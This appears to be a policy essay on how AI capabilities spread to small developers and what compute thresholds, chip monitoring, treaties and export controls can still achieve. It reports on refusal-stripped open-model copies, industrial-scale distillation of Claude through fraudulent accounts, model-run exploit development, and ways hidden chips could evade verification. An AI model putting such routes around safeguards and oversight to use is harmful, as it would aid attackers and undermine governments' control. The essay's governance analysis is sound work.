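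Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has modified. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 entries under a common name for these copies. Many of them may be too weak to help with anything dangerous. But governments should assume that a capable open model's refusals will stop only people who make no effort to get around them.

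### Copying skills from a closed model

Distillation can spread a model's capabilities even if its weights have not been published. Someone sends the model a large number of questions and tasks, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This requires only customer access to the stronger model.

In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, which summarises Anthropic's figures, attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to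 DeepSeek. The two larger campaigns concentrated on coding and using software tools, and DeepSeek's on reasoning.

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, which frontier laboratories apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. But it accused the three companies of breaking its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, places the accusation in a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

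For AI policy, it matters more how much distillation shortens the lag. Anthropic's figures count exchanges with Claude, but don't show how much the copiers' models improved. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's, it would have collected little more than one billion tokens. So Claude's answers may have helped MiniMax a great deal, but they are a less convincing explanation of DeepSeek's progress.

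Ho calls the evidence on efficiency gains from distillation patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pre-training compute was severalfold on science questions but several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several, but doesn't close it completely.

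Laboratories can also keep up by imitating others' work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Ho doubts that imitation favours poorer laboratories much, because richer ones can copy published ideas too. Distillation also can't easily replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Nathan Lambert thinks models usually need reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

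Closed laboratories could lengthen the lag by detecting copiers or keeping their best models to themselves if distillation accounts for most of the catching up. Blocking suspicious accounts would achieve much less if followers rely mainly on imitation and their own computing power. The evidence so far doesn't settle which contributes more. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does badly on the hardest hacking tasks. One possible reason is that a closed model's safeguards block the answers a copier would need to learn those tasks.

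Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. Ho gives these results for R1 and the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on its outputs:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (hard school mathematics contest) | MATH (easier contest problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
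| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics problems but lost more than half of it on the science questions. Ho would be surprised if a copy a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. But if a dangerous task depends on one narrow skill, the small copy may be good enough for a malicious group, and averages over many benchmarks would understate the risk.

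### Fitting a model onto one graphics card

Developers normally store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the parameters to fewer bits, often four, which cuts the memory a model needs to about a quarter but somewhat reduces its quality. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large a quantized model could fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card then priced at under $2,500. The card has about 30 gigabytes of usable memory. After subtracting 2 gigabytes for overhead and 6.6 for the text the model is working on, Epoch calculated that the rest can hold roughly 40 billion parameters.

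Epoch then compared the best open models small enough to run on a single gaming card with the best models of any size, and found that the small models lagged by 6 to 12 months. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six months on a combined index, and twelve months in a public contest where people vote for the better of two answers. It may have changed by late 2026, and Epoch's list of its later work on open models contains no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

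The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Epoch also took its scores from published tests, so any loss of quality from rounding to four bits could add to the lag. The memory calculation allows for 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models can average 20,000 per answer. At that length the working text takes up 15 gigabytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters.

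In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND studied what malicious users could do with models this small. Puri used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard to track how large a model had to be to reach a given average over six benchmarks. The size needed for a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, probably 2024, since the leaderboard closed in early 2025. The highest score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the finding shows that modest capabilities became achievable with smaller models, but we can infer little from it about the frontier.

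Puri also estimated how much computing power harmful campaigns would take. He started from real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and broke each one down into the texts, images and audio clips an attacker would have to generate. He measured what it took to generate each item on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and ran simulations to account for uncertainty about details such as the size of the model and the length of each post or voicemail. For most of the estimates, a single V100 or a high-end Apple computer would be enough. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even his highest estimates.

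These figures measure what it takes to produce the material, not the chance that a campaign succeeds. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and concedes that nobody has fully proven that such models are good enough for every campaign. The harms he studied are also far less severe than a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Still, he found that ordinary work such as transcribing customer calls or predicting protein structures took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

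### Whether the cost of inference still holds attackers back

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that if developers get their best results by using a lot of compute on each answer, publishing or stealing a model's weights would matter less, because whoever has the weights would also need the chips to run the model at full strength. A version from October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), makes the more cautious claim that this would "somewhat" lower the importance of open weights.

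The argument depends on when developers use the extra compute. If they use it to answer customers, every user needs that compute again. But a laboratory can also have a model work through millions of problems at length, then train the next model on the best solutions. The new model's weights then contain the benefit of that compute, and anyone who downloads them gets it without repeating the computation.

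Prices have also fallen fast. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, while GPT-4.1, which performs about as well on many benchmarks, costs roughly a fifteenth as much. GPT-4.1 came out about two years later, so the price of this level of capability fell by a factor of nearly four a year.

AISI's tests give an idea of what an attack might cost. A run of 100 million tokens on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network. On shorter tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

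At these prices, a single attacker can afford to use the skills that open models already have. The cost of inference limits the scale of an operation more than access to the capability, and even a thousand runs with GLM-5.2 would cost only about $46,000. Most buyers at these prices are using another company's data centre, and that company can monitor them and cut them off. An attacker who wants privacy has to find suitable hardware, and the strongest open models are much too large for one gaming graphics card.

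Ord's argument is stronger for the most capable models. According to Epoch AI, the average length of reasoning models' responses has been growing about fivefold a year, slightly faster than the price per token fell between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If both trends continued, the best available answer would become more expensive even as answers as good as last year's best became cheaper. Inference costs would then protect most against attacks that need many long attempts at the limit of what models can do, and that protection would weaken as later models needed fewer steps for the same work.

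## Whether the biggest spenders keep a lasting lead

Open weights and distillation let developers with small budgets stay within months of the frontier. It is less clear whether they can ever catch up, as they would under intermediate decoupling.

### Why the largest developers meet new dangers first

In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) found that methods that need less data let small firms build things that were previously out of reach, but that large firms can apply the same methods to much bigger datasets. They concluded that the common expectation that more efficient methods will help small developers catch up is only partly correct for these methods. Pilz and colleagues extended the reasoning to money spent on compute, and credit Tucker and colleagues for the framework.

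Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021. Far more developers could then afford such a program (the access effect), and a company that still had $1,000 to spend could train a better one (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with three kinds of developer. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a small company has a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group has very little. Their budgets stay constant, and they all benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. At the start, nobody can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz add a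 more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor has already reached by the time the company reaches X.

If everyone has the same methods, whoever spends the most has the best model at any given time and will be first to cross any threshold that depends on general performance. In practice, the leaders have also raised their budgets much faster than everyone else and kept some of their methods secret, which should extend their lead. Pilz and colleagues note an exception for specialised models. For example, a model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host's cells could help someone develop a biological weapon without needing much compute to train. The largest developer may also not notice what its model can do until the public is already using it.

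Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should supervise the largest developers most closely, "at least for a time". Developers should have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results, so that governments can use the adaptation buffer to prepare. But supervising the leaders doesn't stop others from following them. If a leading company finds that a new model is impossible to control and decides not to deploy it, efficiency gains will still allow more and more developers to build a similar model. If the leading companies agree to pause, they will have to persuade more developers to join them each year.

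### The argument that the gap closes

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare frontier models with "meek" ones, which developers train on a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law for a model's prediction error, or loss:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L0

C is effective compute, and A and α are constants. L0 is the error that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, which falls by less and less as compute grows.

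Suppose two developers start with the same compute, C0. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by a factor g each year. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by a factor s each year, while the other developer's budget stays the same. After t years, the gap between their losses is:

gap = A × (g^t × C0)^(−α) − A × ((g × s)^t × C0)^(−α)

Suppose α is 0.154, very close to the 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues use, g and s are both 4, and both developers start with a reducible loss of 1. After t years, the fixed-budget developer's reducible loss is 4^(−0.154t), and the frontier developer's is the square of that, 16^(−0.154t). For numbers between 0 and 1, the difference between a number and its square is largest at 0.5. The gap therefore peaks at 0.25 after about three years, when the fixed-budget developer's loss is 0.5 and the frontier developer's is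 0.25. By year ten the losses are 0.118 and 0.014, and the gap has shrunk to about 0.10. The frontier developer is by then using about a million times as much compute as its rival, and its compute advantage has grown by the same amount every year on a logarithmic scale.

The timing of the peak depends on the exponent. With the much smaller exponent from the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years. Whether the leaders keep raising their spending matters much less. When Gundlach and colleagues assumed that spending growth slowed or stopped after five years, the gap hardly changed, because the leaders were already getting so little for their money.

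A gap of 0.10 may still matter. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. In the example, their formula gives about 11 tokens at the peak and 25 in year ten, so a page of text would still be far more than enough.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best quickly narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. But when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, and they call the data inconclusive. Their theory covers models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to training by trial and error or on text written by other models, methods that developers increasingly use.

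### What has kept the leaders ahead so far

Thompson, who co-wrote the meek-models paper, also helped produce some of the best evidence that compute still matters at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to estimate how much of its performance came from training compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and everything else.

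Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the performance of the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between the two periods, the training compute of the top model rose almost 5,000-fold, while progress in shared methods was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 because shared and private methods improved. Some companies were also far more efficient than others. Microsoft, which made particularly efficient small models, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. According to Mertens and colleagues, secret methods have mainly helped companies build good small models, whereas Pilz and colleagues had suggested that such methods would help the leaders stay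 ahead.

These findings are consistent with the meek-models argument that the gap will widen before it closes, but they show that more compute still helped the leaders. They also predate GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which can miss much of the later training that developers now spend heavily on. The 88% figure may therefore be a poor guide to more recent models.

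### Measures with and without a ceiling

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, published in July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues give an exact condition for the gap to close on measures other than loss. Let P(C) be a model's performance with effective compute C. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor a each year, and a richer developer's by a larger factor b. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if, for any such a and b, the gap disappears over time:

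P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0

A performance measure is called "mighty" if the gap between a bigger spender and a smaller one persists, and "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never makes performance worse, because both developers keep approaching the same limit however much more one of them spends.

A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof also requires the growth to be fairly regular. In the example, where a is 4 and b is 16, the logarithm of each developer's compute grows by a fixed amount every year, and the richer developer's logarithm approaches twice the other's. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio of 2 into a difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a measure that grows like log log C leaves a permanent gap.

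Log log C grows very slowly. Raising a training run from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP would add only 0.69 to it, so a useful measure without a ceiling will almost always favour the biggest spenders.

Two measures of the same skill can differ in whether they have an upper limit. Suppose a model completes a task only if it gets every step right, and it fails each step with probability e. It then completes half of all tasks that are about 0.69/e steps long. Halving the error rate doubles that length, which has no upper limit, but the success rate on tasks of a fixed length can't exceed 100%.

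The table applies this to the two developers in the earlier example. It assumes that both models start with a 1% chance of failing each step and that this chance falls in proportion to their reducible loss.

| Year | Frontier developer's compute advantage | Success on a 20-step task (fixed budget / frontier) | Task length completed half the time, in steps (fixed budget / frontier) |
|---|---|---|---|
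| 0 | None | 82% / 82% | 69 / 69 |
| 3 | 64 times | 90% / 95% | 131 / 249 |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 93% / 98% | 201 / 586 |
| 10 | About 1 million times | 98% / 99.7% | 586 / 4,956 |

In year ten, a customer who needs 20-step tasks done would hardly notice which model did them, but one with a 3,000-step project would have good reason to pay for the frontier model. Tucker and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. A seemingly trivial improvement in a system's accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the number of tasks it can be expected to complete before its first error from 99 to 999.

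The evidence that real models behave this way is limited. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a task takes human experts. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Task length grew roughly as a power of training compute, which is much faster than log log C. However, it levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and many of the lengths were estimated from other benchmarks. Adjusting for how much text each model was trained on improved the fit, but Whitfill and colleagues still don't consider the result decisive.

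No one can extrapolate the trend indefinitely, either. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate their theory by extending METR's seven-month doubling time to 2040. By then, their formula puts the frontier model more than 5,000 years of human work ahead of the fixed-budget one. They call the curves stylised estimates, not forecasts. Their theorem shows what would follow if task length kept growing with compute, but it can't prove that this growth will continue.

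### Which dangers have a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold. Helping a novice make a known pathogen is probably one of them. The chance of success can't exceed 100%, and an attacker who fails may be able to try again, so an improvement from 90% to 99.9% adds much less danger than one from 1% to 90%. Making a pathogen may take many steps, but the number of steps doesn't grow as models improve. Once a cheap model can guide someone through all of them, a frontier model's greater reliability makes little difference to the attacker.

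This reasoning covers only known pathogens. If someone uses a model to design new ones, the harm may keep growing as models improve, for example if better models find pathogens that evade more treatments. It is hard to say what the limit would be, or whether anyone could reach it in a laboratory. The case that frontier models keep a lasting advantage is therefore stronger for designing new weapons than for reproducing old ones, although even a lasting advantage wouldn't necessarily produce a cure.

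Hacking includes both kinds of capability. Exploiting a published flaw in a computer that nobody has updated is a fixed task, and a model that uses little computing power will eventually do it almost every time. Breaking into a system whose defenders keep improving is a contest, so success depends on the defenders' skill as well as the attacker's. Fogelson and colleagues also say there may be no ceiling on the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack or the ability to adapt to an active defender.

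Chess shows the difference between a fixed opponent and an improving one. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, because human players have improved far less than computers. A chess program running in a data centre is stronger still, which makes no difference against a human who would lose to the phone anyway, but could let it beat the phone. Studies of several board games have found that a program's strength grows as a power of its training compute. If hacking works similarly, attackers with fixed budgets will do steadily worse against defenders who use the latest models, and steadily better against organisations that never update their software.

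The comparison is imperfect because attackers and defenders do different jobs. Attackers may benefit from a model that is slightly better at finding flaws, and defenders from one that is better at fixing them. The theory can help predict whether a skill will spread to developers with small budgets, but not which side will gain more from it. So the claim that "cyber offence is unbounded" is too broad, because attacks on neglected systems probably have a ceiling, though attacks on well-defended ones may not.

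The classification also affects what a government can expect from restricting a rival's access to chips. Restrictions only delay a rival from reaching a bounded capability, as long as it still benefits from some progress in hardware and algorithms, but they could preserve a lasting gap in an unbounded one. In both cases, the leaders may first have a long period of clear superiority, which Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window". They suggest that trusted organisations could use this period to gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures, but warn that it also lets small groups accumulate power. The window closes much earlier if someone publishes or steals the model weights.

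### Efficiency and total spending on compute

The leaders can increase their advantage in compute only if they can keep paying for it. In early 2025, Epoch AI forecast that efficiency gains would raise spending on compute, for two reasons. Better algorithms raise the performance a company can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run a better investment. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers buy more of them, especially where AI can replace human labour.

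The record up to then fitted this argument. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while pre-training grew steadily more efficient. This shows that efficiency gains needn't reduce spending, though it doesn't prove that they caused the increase.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. Epoch AI considers the analogy misleading. Greater efficiency has often increased the consumption of water, for example, but more economical cars have mostly just saved their owners money. The effect of a lower price for AI depends on how readily businesses substitute AI for other things they pay for. If they do so very readily, it will raise AI's share of total spending.

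Some kinds of efficiency gain give the leaders more reason to scale up than others. Epoch AI expected the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, to improve even the largest training runs, which gives the leaders a reason to spend more. Distillation mostly helps followers reach a level that others have already reached, so it gives the leaders much less reason to scale up.

Ordinary computing is the best counterexample. As computers became cheaper, spending on them grew from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. That share then fell even though computing power kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people and businesses already had the machines they needed. Spending on AI could follow the same path if customers decide ordinary chatbots are good enough. Epoch AI thinks AI will be different because it could replace workers across much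 of the economy. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% at the time, which would leave room for a hundredfold increase. But that figure assumes AI that can do essentially any job, which Epoch AI acknowledges may not arrive soon.

The disagreement about spending therefore depends on much the same question as the disagreement about ceilings, which is whether customers will keep paying for longer and harder tasks. If they mainly want fixed tasks done well, the leaders will eventually struggle to earn back the cost of larger models, and their advantage in compute will stop growing. If they do keep paying, the leaders will have both the money and the motive to keep building larger models. For this reason, Fogelson and colleagues regard the revenue from AI systems as an exceptionally important measure.

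A slowdown in spending would also slow progress at the frontier. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimated that models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. They assumed that AI systems would not speed up algorithmic research enough to make up for the missing compute.

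## What compute limits, chip export controls and treaty verification can still do

Compute controls weaken in stages as AI capabilities need less computing power, even where chips still give governments some control over frontier development. Compute thresholds go out of date first. Next, the clusters that owners must register become too small for inspectors to find. After that, states can no longer assure one another that they have no secret projects. Control over the computing power used to run models lasts longest, but only for large-scale use.

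### A treaty built on counting chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the treaty that Barnett, one of the co-authors, takes as his starting point in *The Closing Window*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. These are its main limits on compute:

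| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Connecting chips in a cluster | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

To train a model in the middle range, a developer would have to submit all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Running existing models would remain legal.

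The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could do modest training, but a banned run would be impractical.

The ban's threshold is set slightly below the compute used to train leading open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that threshold by mid-2025, and many of them have public weights. The separate limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to those models, but it would not have prevented DeepSeek from transferring R1's skills to Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. Ho estimates that the transfer took less than a hundredth of 10^23 FLOP.

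### The threshold figure

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as difficult to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. But as methods improve, equally capable models will fall below the threshold even if developers aren't trying to evade it. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in about two years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop will take one year.

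Regulators can respond by lowering the compute threshold. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed that an international body lower it as algorithms improve. The European Commission can already amend the threshold in the AI Act. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow the head of its technical body to change the limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days.

However, a lower threshold covers many more developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by 2017 and over 200 by the time it was written. Most of those developers pose no unusual danger, but all of them would have to deal with the regulator, which would need enough staff to handle them.

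*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because frontier training runs have grown so much. Raising it makes sense if the goal is to cover frontier models, but the threshold has to fall if the goal is to cover a fixed level of capability. A law with both goals would need two thresholds.

Some people propose stating the threshold in effective compute, indexed to a base year as economists adjust prices for inflation. The index would need an agreed rate of algorithmic progress, and there isn't one. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become 3.7 × 10^23 if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and 10^22 if they became ten times as efficient.

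An outdated compute threshold does limited damage in the AI Act, because the European Commission can also designate models below it based on their capabilities. A single dangerous model below the treaty's threshold, however, could defeat the treaty's purpose.

### The smallest cluster anyone must register

Lowering the training limit achieves little unless inspectors can find the machines that could exceed it. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the cluster size that requires monitoring must shrink to a third each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. A single H100 would exceed it after two and a half years, or after about 14 months if algorithms improved tenfold a year.

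The treaty's drafters consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The treaty's opening limit of 16 chips is already in that difficult range, and they chose it partly because a lower limit would be even less feasible. Progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, would weaken the limit further.

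A lower limit would also affect different owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Very few individuals have sixteen, but a university department, a small engineering firm or a determined hobbyist could afford one. To enforce a limit that low, governments would have to register individual sales, enter ordinary premises and check what people were computing. An owner might have to move the chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, and a student could need two foreign inspectors to approve a training run.

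If algorithms kept improving, dangerous training would eventually fit on consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these machines, and they say that trying would be morally undesirable. Puri's comparison of harmful campaigns with everyday computing suggests that inspectors looking for such small amounts of computation would mostly find legitimate work.

### Verification between states

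Even if two governments gave up on finding every small cluster, they could still use verification to check that neither was running a secret project with 100,000 chips. This would remain useful as long as the most dangerous models still needed a large project.

Intelligence services can probably locate foreign data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, according to Scher and colleagues. Finding smaller ones depends on sales records, interviews and police powers inside the country where they are located. That country's rivals would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers and spying to check that it had searched honestly.

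Barnett stresses that the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If a state with a million H100s accounted for 99.9% of them, the missing 1,000 could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, three times the treaty's limit. As algorithms improve, the same number of missing chips could train a more capable model, so inspectors would have to count chips more accurately to provide the same assurance.

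Engineers hope that the chips themselves can supply some of this assurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms, including these:

| Check | What it can reveal | Main limitation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Which chips a customer rented and for how long | Leaves out privately owned clusters | In use |
| Classifying work from power, network and chip activity | AI training, with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise | Usable with cooperative providers |
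| Monitoring a site's power and heat | Large clusters | Cannot tell AI training from work such as climate simulation | Usable for rough detection |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Does not show what the chip is computing | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computation it has done | No prototype that could withstand tampering | Needs research |
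| Secure reports from the chip about its work | Agreed facts about a training run, without exposing the code | Current versions do not cover runs across many chips | Needs research |
| Inspecting the site | Whether the declared chips are there | Labour-intensive and intermittent | Usable now |

The mechanisms that a treaty most needs are the least mature. Operation counters may take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, on the four-year planning figure, a small group could use eight H100s to train a model with a capability first reached today. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that once a secure design exists, engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years if governments already know where the chips are. The readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence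 agencies may have made more progress in private.

A counter built into every new AI chip would remain useful as training runs shrink, because it would work on a single chip as well as in a large cluster. It would not cover gaming cards or older chips built without counters. More fundamentally, it would count operations without measuring what the resulting model can do. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with 10^21 FLOP, a perfect counter would correctly record a small, permitted run.

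### Control over running models

Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training no longer contain it. Barnett says governments would then have to detect prohibited uses, such as work on biological weapons or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models, even on clusters of a few GPUs. Either task is much harder than preventing the model from being trained.

His regime assumes that the models already in use are not catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop systems that could, or be modified to do either. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. That judgement needs regular review because, as Barnett notes, AI companies are racing to automate their own research.

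Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained, because a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The weights of a leading open model take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also creates many copies, since developers spread the weights over different machines and save intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every copy, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for a dishonest developer than for an outside thief. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks the developer would need continued surveillance, which might begin after a copy had already left.

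Limits on large-scale use can still work after limits on training have failed. A state that wants to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model needs data centres that inspectors can find, though a criminal who needs only one copy may escape notice. With the algorithms of 2025, inspectors could also restrict how fast a data centre's chips exchange data, so that it could run models but not train them.

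### What governments could lose for good

Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all came to want to. He identifies 15 pathways in four groups and judges how reversible each would be:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with chip monitoring |
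| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate autonomously | None | None |
| Political feasibility | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

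The almost irreversible pathways all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. A government can't make researchers forget a better training method, but it can search for smuggled chips, even though smuggling leaves few records. The pathways also reinforce one another. For example, untracked chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

Barnett makes five recommendations, which he considers fairly cheap:

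- Governments should track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- They should keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of manufacturing equipment.
- They should pay for research into chip monitoring.
- They should require AI companies to report capabilities, incidents and hardware, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors at the companies.
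- The United States and China should start to exchange information, such as the locations of their major data centres.

Most of these five measures address hardware, and Barnett's table lists nothing in hardware as almost impossible to reverse. Reporting on capabilities could warn a government before a company trains a dangerous model, but none of the measures would slow algorithmic progress.

He also argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. This is a good reason to start keeping chip records, which are hard to reconstruct later. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend or how far to intrude, since the same uncertainty would have justified acting in 2023 and may still do so in 2030.

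### What export controls still achieve

American policy on chip exports to China has changed direction several times. The Trump administration rescinded a broader export framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in one quarter, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

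The day before, the United States had acted to close two ways around the controls, smuggling through other countries and renting chips in foreign data centres. According to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres with American AI chips must check their customers more strictly.

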